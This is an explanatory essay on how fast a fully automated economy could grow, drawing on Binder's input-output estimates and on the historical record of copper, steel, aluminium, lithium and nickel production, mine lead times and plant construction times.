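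Saving more than about 70% of GDP brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which is still occupied and is of little use for building factories.

A small autonomous sector could also start the process without the rest of the economy changing much. In a simpler model, investors put 13% of GDP into automated factories that reinvest everything they make, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector grows exponentially.

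The timetable starts when full automation becomes possible, with an all-knowing planner directing investment. Real companies would lose time working out what to build, and the first automated factories would probably take longer than later ones. But by the time AI could do all the work, the economy might already have built many of the factories, robots and power stations it needed.

### Methods that use less capital

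Today's production methods developed in countries where labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap, so companies there buy durable machines to save on workers. If robots made labour cheap and capital could double within a year, the best choice would often be simpler equipment, more robot workers and less durable buildings.

In the third part, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow by changing its methods without inventing new ones. The best-supported change is to remove what exists only for human employees, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Doing this and cutting building times to the fastest demonstrated raises growth from 0.68 to about 0.88 a year at emergency utilization. Running average plants more like the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and using more robot labour could together raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

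These further gains are less certain. The upper figure depends on how far each kind of equipment could be slimmed down, and Binder reports that the AI model Claude supplied those limits from engineering judgment rather than measurements. The estimate for cheap labour extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a fall of more than 90%.

Binder's other approach is to calculate the free-labour growth rate from the 1947 tables for American industry. This rate is more than twice the 2017 rate, because industry has since replaced workers with machines. A mill that employs fifty people can need less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern mill that employs five. Employing more people was a disadvantage when wages were high, but needing less equipment would be an advantage in a robot economy.

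Not every industry can go back to old methods, because the economy of 1947 had no way to make robots or AI chips, and many products have changed too much to compare. Binder finds that 97 of the 398 industries can be compared with at least some earlier years, and a computer program chooses the cheapest combination of methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With only the closest comparisons, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours, and without the overhead for human workers, growth reaches 1.12 a year. With all 97 industries and most of the other changes, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

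Binder's central range for the growth rate after changing methods is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling roughly every four to eight months, if everything is reinvested. Binder did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores and scarcer fuels for these methods. Lags also matter more at these growth rates.

### The doubling of robots and the energy to make them

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar starting figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimating that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double the number of robots about once a year. They also expect AI to raise output before robots replace people, by directing human workers better. The agreement with Binder gives some support to the figure, but both estimates assume full automation, so they aren't evidence that it will happen.

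Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to become faster as technology improves. One reason is the experience curve: a product's cost tends to fall by a similar proportion each time total production doubles. In an industry that doubles yearly, those cost reductions come quickly. Suppose two doublings of production halve the equipment and labour needed for each robot, and the doubling time falls in proportion. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next three take about eight and a half, six and four. If this pattern continued indefinitely, it would produce infinitely many robots in under three and a half years, so it must break down at some point. The limit could still be much faster than today's factories can manage, since some microbes double in hours, though they can't make steel or carry electricity over long distances.

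A reader of their essay objected that a solar-powered factory has to wait for its panels to collect enough energy to make the next set. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calls this wait the energy payback time and notes that it limits growth. If panels take one year to produce the energy that went into making them, growth can't exceed a rate of 1 a year, even if all their electricity goes into making more panels. If only a third of it did, the limit would be 0.33. From the 2017 tables, with solar power replacing fossil fuels, Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years for electricity generation, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

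Better designs could raise that limit substantially. Today's panels contain a lot of material so that they can survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder describes thin panels built to last one year, using perovskites, light-absorbing materials that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale for this purpose. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After accounting for the factories that make the system and the delays between steps, Binder estimates that energy supply would allow a doubling about every 16 days. This limit covers only the power system, but robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they may slow growth more.

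### How much the assumptions matter

All these calculations assume that machines can already do every necessary job. Many economists doubt that this is the right starting point. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines past automation in the United States task by task. It finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has helped mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The tasks that people still do then limit total output, even when machines do the rest extremely well.

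Binder answers that a few such tasks would cause little trouble at first, because workers freed from other jobs could take them on. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labor ran short, and Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks in the meantime. If people had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold. The argument also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. If that work were commissioning chemical plants, most of them would need years of training, and the shortage could appear well before output first doubled.

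Binder also argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it leaves open how quickly the last important tasks will be automated. If that takes decades, the self-reproduction rate won't help much in predicting growth until then.

Another weakness is that broad industry averages can hide a scarce component. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so American factories have to make the machines it now imports, using the methods of the most similar American industry. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder points out that the first calculation is about an economy already built for growth, which could make up for a slow component by giving more capacity to the industry that makes it. This works when the component takes a lot of equipment to make, but less well when it takes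 many years, as the example with 5% of capital showed. Binder leaves order backlogs out of the lags, reasoning that time spent in a queue is not building time.

The assumed building times are optimistic, though less so in the main estimate than in the later ones. An average lag of six months for structures corresponds to about a year of construction, while most factories now take one to two years. The faster cases in the third part remove all the time spent on permits and regulation, and assume robot crews working day and night.

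The assumption about consumption may be the most doubtful. The formula for delay implies that, with mining costs and lags included, keeping growth above 30% would require people to reinvest about 40% of net output at emergency utilization, or a little under a quarter at 168 hours a week. In the United States today, most investment only replaces what wears out. Several mild obstacles can also add up. If the economy ran on solar power at Binder's projected cost, reinvested half its output and had the same modest lags, it would grow by about 23% a year at emergency utilization. That is far faster than any large economy has grown, but slightly below the threshold for explosive growth.

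Binder expects competition to keep saving rates high. If two countries start at the same size and can each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years. Binder similarly argues that a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so a ban would have to cover almost every country and last indefinitely. Slow adoption by companies would delay the boom by a few years, which Binder considers minor when nobody knows whether AI capable of all this will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

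These replies concern what governments and companies would want to do, which input-output tables don't show. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the calculations provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Their strongest result is that, with today's methods and all the labour it needs, industry takes one or two years to produce its own value in new equipment. A slower boom would therefore need some other explanation, such as incomplete automation, high consumption or long delays in a few essential goods.

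## The historical record of growth in mining and metal production

Binder's calculations suggest that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in a year or two. Metal producers have never expanded that fast for long. The world's copper mines, for instance, took 28 years to double their output, from 1997 to 2025. Production statistics go back more than a century and are the most direct record of how fast mines and furnaces have grown. But companies produce only what they expect to sell, so past growth rates don't necessarily show how fast production could have grown.

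### Output since 1900

The table gives world output in millions of tonnes. The steel figures come from the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026*. The rest come from the US Geological Survey (USGS), including its *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*.

| Material | Earliest year | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | Average growth per year | Fastest decade from a record year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
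| Steel | 189 (1950) | 189 | 850 | 1,849 | 3.1% | 6.3% (1950–60) |
| Copper, mined | 0.5 (1900) | 2.4 | 13.2 | 23 | 3.1% | 7.0% (1906–16) |
| Aluminium, excluding scrap | 0.007 (1900) | 1.5 | 24.3 | 74 | 7.7% | 22.6% (1903–13) |
| Cement | 62 (1926) | 133 | 1,660 | 3,800 | 4.2% | 9.9% (1948–58) |
| Lithium, outside the US | 0.006 (1994) | – | – | 0.29 | 13.3% | 25.1% (2015–25) |

The lithium figures start in 1994 because the older series in USGS's *Lithium Statistics* (2008) gives the whole weight of the minerals and brine, not just the lithium in them. The steel figures before 2010 are five years apart, so they could miss a decade of slightly faster growth.

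The last column counts only decades that began with output at a record level, for the same reason that Erdil and Besiroglu exclude recoveries from their definition of explosive growth. The rule matters most for aluminium, whose output grew by an average of 30% a year between 1933 and 1943. That would otherwise be the fastest decade in the table, but 1933 was the bottom of the Depression, when output was half its 1929 level, and 1943 was the wartime peak. From 1929 to 1943, growth averaged 15% a year. None of these materials has grown by 30% a year for a decade from a record level, although lithium has come fairly close.

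### Aluminium in its first decades

In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found a cheap way to make aluminium. They dissolved alumina, a compound refined from bauxite ore, in a molten salt and passed an electric current through it. World output was only 6,800 tonnes in 1900, but it grew by about 21% a year to reach 45,000 tonnes in 1910.

Bauxite was plentiful, and hydroelectric dams supplied cheap power. The aluminum industry was also so small that a single new plant made a large difference to output. A smelter that was due to open in Indonesia at the end of 2025 can make 500,000 tonnes a year (Merrill 2026, *Aluminum*), more than the whole world made in 1937.

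Producers found buyers for this metal by making it cheaper. Between 1900 and 1950, the American price fell by about 80% after adjusting for inflation, while world output rose more than 200-fold.

Growth stopped several times, each time because demand collapsed. Output fell by 44% in 1921 and by half between 1929 and 1933. New American smelters helped raise output to a peak in 1943, but it then fell by about 60% in three years and did not pass that peak until 1952. Output grew by 12% a year in the 1950s, but by only 2.3% a year between 1980 and 2000. The inflation-adjusted price roughly halved over those twenty years, so a shortage of smelters can't explain the slowdown.

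### Chinese steel and cement after 2000

China's steel production grew from roughly 130 million tonnes in 2000 to 640 million in 2010, or about 17% a year, even though the industry was already one of the world's largest. The average annual increase was about 50 million tonnes, which is more than Germany makes in a year. China's cement production grew from about 600 million tonnes to 1.9 billion over the same ten years, or about 12% a year. World steel output grew almost 9% in 2004 and passed a billion tonnes for the first time, according to USGS.

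The technology was mature, so Chinese companies could build furnaces and kilns to existing designs. State banks lent at low interest rates, and local governments competed to attract heavy industry, much as Indonesia's government later promoted nickel. Demand was enormous because the country was building cities, railways and factories at the same time. The state-owned group China Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker, now produces almost as much steel as the whole country did in 2000.

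China's steelmakers rely mostly on imported iron ore. In 2024 the country mined about 300 million tonnes and imported 1.24 billion, nearly three-quarters of world imports, according to the World Steel Association. Most of the world's exports came from Australia and Brazil. Because a country can draw on other countries' mines, it can expand its steelmaking faster than the world as a whole can. Steel output outside China has grown by less than 1% a year since 2000.

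Steelmakers kept adding capacity after demand slowed. *Iron and Steel* (Fenton and Tuck, 2019) reports that world steelmaking capacity rose from about 1.05 billion tonnes a year in 2000 to 2.38 billion in 2016, when output was 1.63 billion. Chinese steel use fell by 17% between 2021 and 2025, and world output was 6% lower in 2025 than in 2021.

World cement output has also fallen, from 4.08 billion tonnes in 2017 (Cement Americas, *USGS Releases 2017 Minerals Yearbook*, 2020) to 3.8 billion in 2025 (Hatfield, *Cement*, 2026). Chinese kilns ran at only 48% of capacity that year (SunSirs, *The Cement Industry in 2026*, 2026). China had plenty of kilns and limestone, but it was putting up fewer buildings. Output in the rest of the world rose by 3.3% (S&P Global, 2026).

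### Lithium since 2015

Lithium output was almost flat in the early 2010s. IndexMundi's *Salient Lithium Statistics*, a copy of a USGS table, shows output excluding the United States of 30,700 tonnes in 2012 and 30,800 in 2015. Sales of electric cars then rose rapidly, and by 2025 lithium output was more than nine times its 2015 level.

Lithium prices rose sharply twice. The annual average for lithium carbonate, the compound that many battery makers buy, went from $6,500 a tonne in 2015 to $17,000 in 2018, according to USGS (2020). It then fell, before the Chinese spot price rose almost fivefold during 2021. USGS reports that lithium output grew by 29% that year and by 38% in 2022.

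Lithium companies could respond quickly because they already knew of large deposits, especially in Australian rock and Chilean salt lakes, and because the quantities were small. Annual output rose by about 260,000 tonnes over ten years, which is roughly 1% of the copper mined in a single year. Two new operations raised Mali's lithium output from 770 tonnes in 2024 to 9,400 in 2025.

Prices then fell from an average of $63,700 a tonne in 2022 to $9,000 in 2025 (Jaskula 2026, *Lithium*). Some companies cut output or postponed expansions, but world output still rose by 31% in 2025. Jaskula attributes this partly to the high prices of 2021 to early 2023, so some of the response came two to four years later, when producers were making more lithium than customers used.

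The boom may now be slowing. Mining Technology's *Various project ramp-ups set to boost global lithium output in 2026* (2026) forecasts growth of 15% in 2026. For 2025, it estimates higher output than Jaskula does but slower growth, of only about 20%, so a difference of a few percentage points in a single year's lithium growth means little.

### Why growth slows as an industry gets larger

Percentage growth has slowed partly because an industry must add more output each year than it did the year before to keep growing at the same rate. In the first decade of the twentieth century, aluminium producers added an average of 3,800 tonnes to their annual output each year, and output grew by 21% a year. Since 2000 they have added about 2 million tonnes each year, over five hundred times as much, but growth has averaged only 4.6%.

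Demand also tends to level off. A new material can grow quickly by replacing older ones or going into new products, but once it has most of the market, its sales depend on how fast the economy grows. A country also needs less steel once it has built its main railways and housing. Steel use in China fell from 669 kg per person in 2021 to 562 kg in 2025, which is still more than twice the American figure.

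A small industry can also draw on capacity in the rest of the economy. Lithium companies could order trucks, crushers and power equipment from manufacturers that already served much larger industries. Doubling lithium mining adds little to the demand for trucks, but truck makers would need new factories if all mining doubled.

This last difference makes the early growth of aluminium and lithium a poor guide to an economy in which every industry expands at once. Such an economy would have no idle suppliers to draw on, so it could not grow faster than its self-reproduction rate. The slow growth of mature industries is an equally poor guide, because demand for their products also grew slowly. Steel production has grown by 3% a year in a world economy that grew at about the same rate, and a much faster-growing economy would need much more steel.

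### What faster growth would require of copper mines

Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The table shows how much they would produce, in millions of tonnes, at three growth rates.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years | New capacity in the first year | New capacity in the tenth year | Total mined in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
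| 3% | 31 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 270 |
| 10% | 60 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 400 |
| 30% | 317 | 6.9 | 73 | 1,270 |

At 3% annual growth, copper miners would have to expand output at roughly the rate they have for a century. At 10%, they would have to add 2.3 million tonnes in the first year, while the largest increase in any year between 1900 and 2007 was about 1 million tonnes, in 1996. At 30%, the new capacity needed in the first year would exceed the output of Chile, the largest producer, which mined 5.3 million tonnes in 2025. The new capacity needed in the tenth year would be more than three times current world output.

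These figures leave out mines that close. If mines producing 3% of the world's copper ran out each year, replacing them would roughly double the new capacity needed for 3% annual growth, but add only about a tenth to the new capacity needed for 30% growth. In ten years of 30% growth, miners would extract about twice as much copper as people had mined in all of history up to 2015.

### Weak demand or limited supply

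Copper prices help show whether weak demand or limited supply held output back. The price rises when buyers want more copper than mines can deliver and falls when they want less. The inflation-adjusted US price shows that both have happened several times.

| Period | Growth of world mine output per year | Change in price over the period | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–32 | −22% | −61% | Demand collapsed |
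| 1974–84 | 1.0% | −59% | Demand was weak |
| 1995–2001 | 5.4% | −52% | Supply outran demand |
| 2003–06 | 3.0% | +237% | Supply fell behind demand |

The decade after 1974 was one of the slowest for growth in copper output, but the price fell by more than half, so that growth rate is almost no guide to how fast miners could have expanded. In the late 1990s output grew by more than 5% a year even though copper was getting cheaper, so supply could have grown at least that fast. In 2002 producers in Chile and the United States cut back and world output dipped, even though mining companies added more than 400,000 tonnes of capacity that year.

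Chinese demand then surged, and by 2006 the price of copper was more than three times its 2003 level. Miners had a strong incentive to produce as much as they could, but output rose by only 9% over those three years. This is the clearest evidence in the copper series of a limit on how fast supply can grow.

The price test has weaknesses. A price can fall because production has become cheaper, as aluminium's did, rather than because demand is weak. Governments can also fix prices, as the United States did in the Second World War, when the copper price stayed at $265 a tonne from 1941 to 1945 despite enormous military demand. Prices also respond to politics. The copper price rose 40% during 2025 and reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026, according to *RANKED* (2026), an article on the largest copper mines. Flanagan reports that analysts attributed the rise in the American price mainly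 to uncertainty about tariffs, and the average price in London for 2025 was only 6% higher than in 2024. The rise could look like the result of a supply limit, because mine output was flat in 2025, with serious disruptions and a 30% fall in Indonesia's output.

Government policy can also stop output from growing. China makes about 60% of the world's aluminium and accounted for almost all the industry's growth for most of the past two decades. It has now nearly reached its government's limit of 45 million tonnes a year. The government could lift this limit, which S&P Global says it imposed in 2018 to make the industry modernize. World output rose by only about 1% in 2025, the slowest growth since 2020, according to AlCircle's *World primary aluminium production growth hits 5-year low in 2025*.

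Growth rates for most of the past century are therefore best read as minimums for how fast supply could have grown. Copper and steel suppliers managed at least 3% a year while the world economy was growing at about that pace, which doesn't rule out that they could have managed 10%. China built more steelworks and cement kilns than it needed, which suggests that those industries, at least, could have grown faster if customers had wanted more.

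Periods of very high prices are better evidence of how fast output can grow at most, but they have been short. In 1916, during the First World War, the copper price rose by 63% and world output rose by 34%, to well above the previous record. Output then stayed almost level for two years while demand remained high. This is consistent with an industry that could run its existing plant harder at once but needed longer to build more.

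The same distinction may explain much of the difference between copper after 2003 and lithium after 2021. Copper output grew by 9% in three years of rising prices, while lithium output nearly tripled in four. The lithium industry was far smaller, so each new mine raised output by a larger percentage. But lithium output also kept growing fast after the price collapsed, as projects started during the boom began to produce. Three years was too short for most new copper mines to be developed and begin producing.

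## How long new mines and refineries take

Copper miners could not open many new mines in response to the price rise after 2003, because a new mine usually takes well over a decade to develop. Most of that time passes before construction starts. Some of it is spent drilling and testing, but many deposits also wait for permits, court rulings, investors or a better price. An automated economy might shorten the drilling and testing by a very different amount than the waiting.

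### From discovery to full production

Geologists use maps, soil samples and airborne surveys to decide where to drill. If a hole hits promising rock, they drill many more to estimate how much metal the deposit holds, while metallurgists test how much of it they can extract. Engineers then write a series of increasingly detailed studies. Directors and banks rely on the last of these, the feasibility study, to decide whether to pay for the mine. Proving that a deposit is worth mining can take years and sometimes cost more than a billion dollars, according to S&P Global's *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024).

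Permit applications run alongside this work. The US government estimates that an environmental impact statement for a mine on federal land takes about four years. Before it can start, officials often spend years deciding whether the company's plan is complete enough to review. Once the company has its permits and money, builders remove the rock above the ore or sink shafts to reach it. They also build a concentrator, power lines and a dam to hold the waste. Output then rises gradually during a period called ramp-up.

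The table gives the average number of years for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, from the same study.

| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | Wait before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
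| All mines (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Companies spend much of the wait before construction raising money and obtaining building permits. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) that major mines opening in the 2010s took over 16 years on average to develop, with more than 12 for exploration and feasibility studies and four to five for construction. The agency's 2026 outlook gives about 17 years for copper mines, according to *Acid test*, an article on the news site MINING.COM.

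All these figures count only the time to first production. According to a report quoted by the mining magazine The Assay, mines often need around ten more years to reach the output they were designed for.

### What the averages measure

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), S&P Global's latest study, covers 232 projects and reports that the 203 mines already operating took an average of 14 years to open. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies but are not yet producing, and they will have taken an average of nearly 30 years if they open when expected. The average for all 232 is 16 years.

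Manalo describes a 30-year lead time as five times that of the 1990s, but much of the difference comes from which mines the study included. It covers only discoveries made since 1990, so a mine that opened in 1999 can't have taken more than nine years.

This effect can be large. Suppose companies found the same number of deposits every year from 1990, and half of each year's deposits took 10 years to become mines while the other half took 30. The true average would be 20 years, but the mines that had opened by the end of 2025 would average only about 14, because most of the slow ones would still be waiting. Lead times would also seem to double, from 10 years for mines that opened before 2020 to 20 years for those that opened from 2020 on, although the true average had stayed the same.

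Lead times have probably lengthened. In a 2024 analysis that includes some deposits found in the 1980s, S&P Global reported an average of 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009, and 17.9 years for those that opened between 2020 and 2023. MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017) uses a better method, tracking each decade's discoveries and measuring what share have become mines after a given number of years. Companies had developed 45% of 4,676 discoveries made since 1950, after a simple average of 12.4 years. But recent discoveries were becoming mines less often and more slowly, and the firm put the current delay at about 20 years.

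The choice of mines also affects comparisons between countries. Among mines that have opened since 2002, American ones took 13 years on average, compared with 16 worldwide. But there are only three of them, and none is on federal land. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues add ten American projects that have not opened, the American average rises to 29 years. They assumed that projects without a start date would open in 2030, which they call optimistic. On this wider measure, which covers 268 mines and projects, the average is 34 years in Zambia, 27 in Canada and 20 in Australia. Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo take roughly 10 to 15 years, according to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*. The American mining industry's trade association partly funded the study, though S&P says the association supplied no data.

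A long lead time can include years when no one was working on the mine. Geologists found the Bystrinskoye copper deposit in Russia in 1986. Its owners finished the feasibility study in 2011 but did not open the mine until 2018, partly because they had trouble getting funding. Several nickel deposits discovered in the 1980s and 1990s went undeveloped while low prices made it hard to raise money.

MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025) found that 52% of 250 copper and gold projects that had reached the study stage had stalled. Half of the stalled projects had environmental, social or governance problems. The other half, about 65 projects, had poor economics, and a higher price might revive them. Miners in a boom would start with deposits like these, so the average time from discovery to production overstates how long the first new supply would take.

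### Resolution Copper

Even a rich and well-known deposit can take decades to develop. Geologists found Resolution, an Arizona copper deposit that belongs to Rio Tinto and BHP, in 1995, and Rio Tinto aims to open the mine in the mid-2030s. The owners expect it to yield more than 18 million tonnes of copper over its life, according to *Rio Tinto targets mid 2030s for Arizona copper mine opening* (2026). That is about nine months of world mine output at the 2025 rate.

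The ore lies more than a kilometre beneath Oak Flat, a site sacred to many Apache people and until recently federal land. In 2014 Congress passed a law to exchange Oak Flat for other land the company owned. The US Forest Service published an environmental impact statement in January 2021, but the government withdrew it within weeks, and a new version did not appear until June 2025. Opponents then won a court order stopping the exchange, but on 13 March 2026 an appeals court allowed it to go ahead. Eos' *Supreme Court rejects tribal appeal to halt planned copper mine* reports that the judges acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice". The court refused to reconsider in September, and the Center for Biological Diversity promised to pursue every remaining legal option (*Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer*, 2026).

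Resolution Copper now has the land but still needs state permits for water, air and waste. According to Rio Tinto's *Resolution Copper completes historic land exchange*, the company is spending about $500 million over two years on drilling, underground work and other preparations. The drilling will cover the 30% of the deposit that was previously out of reach. Rio Tinto expects production to start in the mid-2030s, about forty years after discovery, according to SMM's *Rio Tinto Aims for Mid-2030s Start at Arizona's Resolution Copper Mine* (2026). The owners have not yet made a final decision to build the mine.

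The dispute over Oak Flat explains most of the delay since 2014. But even with the land secured, the company expects to need most of another decade, partly because the mine is so deep. The project has two shafts about 2,100 metres deep, and miners took about six years to sink one of them, or roughly a metre a day. They finished it in 2014, so this work overlapped with the wait for permits and may not have delayed the mine at all. In a country that approved mines quickly, sinking the shaft could have determined how soon the mine opened.

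### Indonesia's nickel boom

Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore on 1 January 2020, two years earlier than planned, to make companies process it in the country. Chinese companies invested or committed about $30 billion, according to the IEA, much of it in industrial parks at Morowali and Weda Bay. An earlier ban, in 2014, had brought Chinese smelter builders to Morowali, so they already had experience there.

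Indonesia mined about 850,000 tonnes of nickel in 2019 and 2.2 million in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, a rise of about 21% a year. The increase equalled half of world mine output in 2019. Nickel prices rose until 2022 and then fell. The fall forced some producers in other countries to close, but Indonesia's output kept growing.

Several things made this possible. The ore lies near the surface, so miners need no shafts. The smelters used proven furnaces that builders could copy. The industrial parks had their own ports and coal-fired power stations. The government wanted the plants and approved them quickly. The IEA warned at the time about carbon emissions and the disposal of mining waste.

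The deposits were also old discoveries. The government granted mining rights at Weda Bay in 1998, but the owners did not start construction until 2018. The first furnace produced metal in April 2020, more than twenty years after the deposit was discovered, which is longer than average for a nickel mine. But with a known deposit, a willing government and a standard design, building the mine and smelter took less than two years.

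### Expanding existing mines

Expanding an existing mine avoids the search for a deposit, and the mine already has roads, power and trained staff. Expansions can also add a lot of capacity. In 2021 the IEA reported that the largest lithium mine, Greenbushes in Australia, and the largest brine operation, in Chile's Salar de Atacama, were both expanding their capacity more than 2.5 times. In November 2026 the American company Freeport approved a $4.5 billion expansion of its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona (Jamasmie 2026, *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win*). Freeport's earlier plans allowed three to four years for construction.

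However, the investment needed per tonne of new copper capacity at existing mines has risen 65% since 2020, to a level once typical of new mines, according to *Acid test*. Expansion also uses up the ore sooner, so a 40-year supply would last only 10 years at four times the rate. Expansions could supply the first one or two doublings of explosive growth, but new mines would have to be close to opening by then.

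### Smelters and refineries

Companies can usually build a smelter faster than they can develop a mine, because they can choose the site and reuse a design. Since 2005 China has accounted for more than 90% of the growth in world copper smelting, and its share of capacity has risen from about 15% to 50%, according to the *Executive summary* of the IEA's 2026 outlook. Chinese smelting capacity has grown faster than the supply of concentrate. Smelters normally charge mines a fee for treating concentrate, but in 2026 the benchmark fee fell to zero for the first time. Smelting capacity therefore does not currently limit copper supply.

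Chinese companies have built large copper smelters in two to three years. Few Western companies have built one recently, but the available example, Freeport's Manyar smelter in Indonesia, suggests that construction need not be much slower. Freeport began building it in October 2021 and finished in June 2024. A fire in October 2024 stopped the smelter for months, and it did not produce refined copper until July 2025.

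Refining projects outside the leading producer country need 20% to more than 150% more capital and cost about 50% more to run, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). The agency attributes the extra capital cost to the lack of a large industrial base nearby. Builders outside that country also wait longer for equipment. For example, only one or two specialized suppliers outside China make equipment for refining gallium to very high purity.

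Ramp-up can take longer than construction because a refinery is a chain of chemical processes that have to work together. Ore can behave differently from the samples engineers tested, acid corrodes pipes, and solids build up inside vessels. Operators correct one fault and then discover the next. Battery and chip makers also have to test and approve the product, and the IEA says the fine-tuning needed to meet their standards is often slow.

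Plants that dissolve nickel ore in hot acid under pressure have had some of the worst ramp-ups. The Goro plant in New Caledonia started production in 2010 but never reached its planned 60,000 tonnes of nickel a year. Ramu, a Chinese plant in Papua New Guinea, opened in 2012 and took about five years to reach its design capacity of a little over 30,000 tonnes. The Chinese-led Huayue plant at Morowali in Indonesia went from the start of construction to first production in under two years, and was running close to its planned 60,000 tonnes a year by mid-2022, although the IEA had doubted in 2021 that such plants in Indonesia would open on time. Chinese engineers had learned from Ramu, so the Indonesian plants had fewer problems to solve. An automated economy that built the same refinery many times might also ramp up each one faster, but the first of each new kind could still take years.

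### Permits in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently tried to approve mines faster. In 2026 South32's Hermosa zinc and manganese project in Arizona became the first mine to complete FAST-41, an American programme that coordinates federal reviews and publishes their timetables. *South32 breaks decade-long US permit curse at Arizona project* reports that federal approval took just over two years, in a state where such reviews have often taken more than a decade. The Permitting Dashboard's *South32 Hermosa Critical Minerals Project* (2023) shows that the project joined the programme in May 2023, about three years before the final decision in July 2026. By either measure, officials who make approval a priority can shorten it by years.

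The mine was still delayed despite faster approval. In April 2026 South32 raised its cost estimate for the first stage by more than 50% and postponed production to the first half of 2028, according to SMM's *South32's Hermosa Project Advances in US Federal Permitting, Taylor Deposit Nears Production*.

Other governments have reversed their decisions. Ecuador granted an environmental licence to the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked it in October, after protests by Indigenous groups and farmers who feared for their water. Peru revoked the permit for the Tia Maria copper project in April 2026 and restored it 11 days later.

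Rio Tinto obtained exploration rights at Simandou, a huge iron ore deposit in Guinea, in 1997, but the first ore was not loaded until October 2025. Disputes over ownership and terms took up most of the intervening years. The project's partners built the port and more than 600 kilometres of railway in the last four or five years of that period.

### What automation could shorten

Construction took 2.4 of the 16.2 years for the average copper mine, so robots that built twice as fast would save only about 14 months. Larger savings would have to come from the stages before construction. AI could choose drilling targets, interpret the results and design the mine much faster than engineers do now, and investors are already putting more venture capital into AI for exploration. More drilling rigs could also work on a deposit at once, but manufacturers would have to build them first. When Resolution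 Copper hired four large remote-controlled rigs in 2026, the manufacturer was still making two of them, according to International Mining's *Resolution Copper accelerates exploration underground development with major drilling Redpath contracts* (2026).

Automated crews could also develop hundreds of deposits in parallel. Long lead times would then matter less, if companies started enough mines early enough. In an economy growing at 30% a year, companies would have to build for an economy almost three times its current size with a four-year lead time, and almost fourteen times with a ten-year lead time. Few investors would risk that much money on a forecast, so shorter lead times would also make it easier to finance enough mines.

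Some steps would be harder to speed up. Only the people who live near a mine or hold its site sacred can consent to it, although governments in a race for growth might override them. Measuring how a river changes through the seasons takes at least a year. Metallurgists test some copper ores by trickling acid through columns of crushed rock for months. They can run a hundred columns at once, but they can't make the copper dissolve much faster. Crews sinking a shaft drill, blast, clear the rock and line the walls at a single face, which has no room for a second team.

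Underground accidents can also reduce a mine's output for years. In September 2025 a deadly mudflow hit Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines. Its owners already had the deposit, the equipment and trained crews, but the IEA does not expect output to recover fully until 2028.

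## How long factories, chip plants and power stations take to build

Most factories and power stations, like smelters, take much less time to build than mines, typically two or three years from the start of construction to first production. Nuclear reactors take far longer, while a large solar farm takes about a year.

### The stages of a project

Before construction starts, the developer picks a site, designs the plant and applies for permits and a power supply. Contractors then level the ground, pour the foundations and put up the frame, walls and roof. Installers bring in the equipment and connect it to electricity, water and control systems. Commissioning and ramp-up follow, as at a refinery.

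The table gives years from the start of construction to first production, so it leaves out the time needed to get permits and to ramp up to full output. The typical figures are rough, because plants of the same type differ greatly in size.

| Plant | Typical time in years | A fast example |
|---|---|---|
| Car factory | 2–3 (US, Europe) | Under 1 (Tesla, Shanghai, China) |
| Fab | About 2 (world), 2.5 (US) | 1.6 (average for Japan, 1990–2020) |
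| Steel mill using scrap | 2–3 (US) | A little over 2 (Big River Steel, US) |
| Large gas power station | 2–3 (US) | About 2.3 (three Siemens plants, Egypt) |
| Large solar farm | About 1 (US) | 0.7 (Kamuthi, India) |
| Nuclear reactor | 5–6 (China), over 10 (US, Europe) | 4 (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan) |
| Large data centre | 1.5–2 (US) | About 1.3 (first buildings at Abilene, US) |

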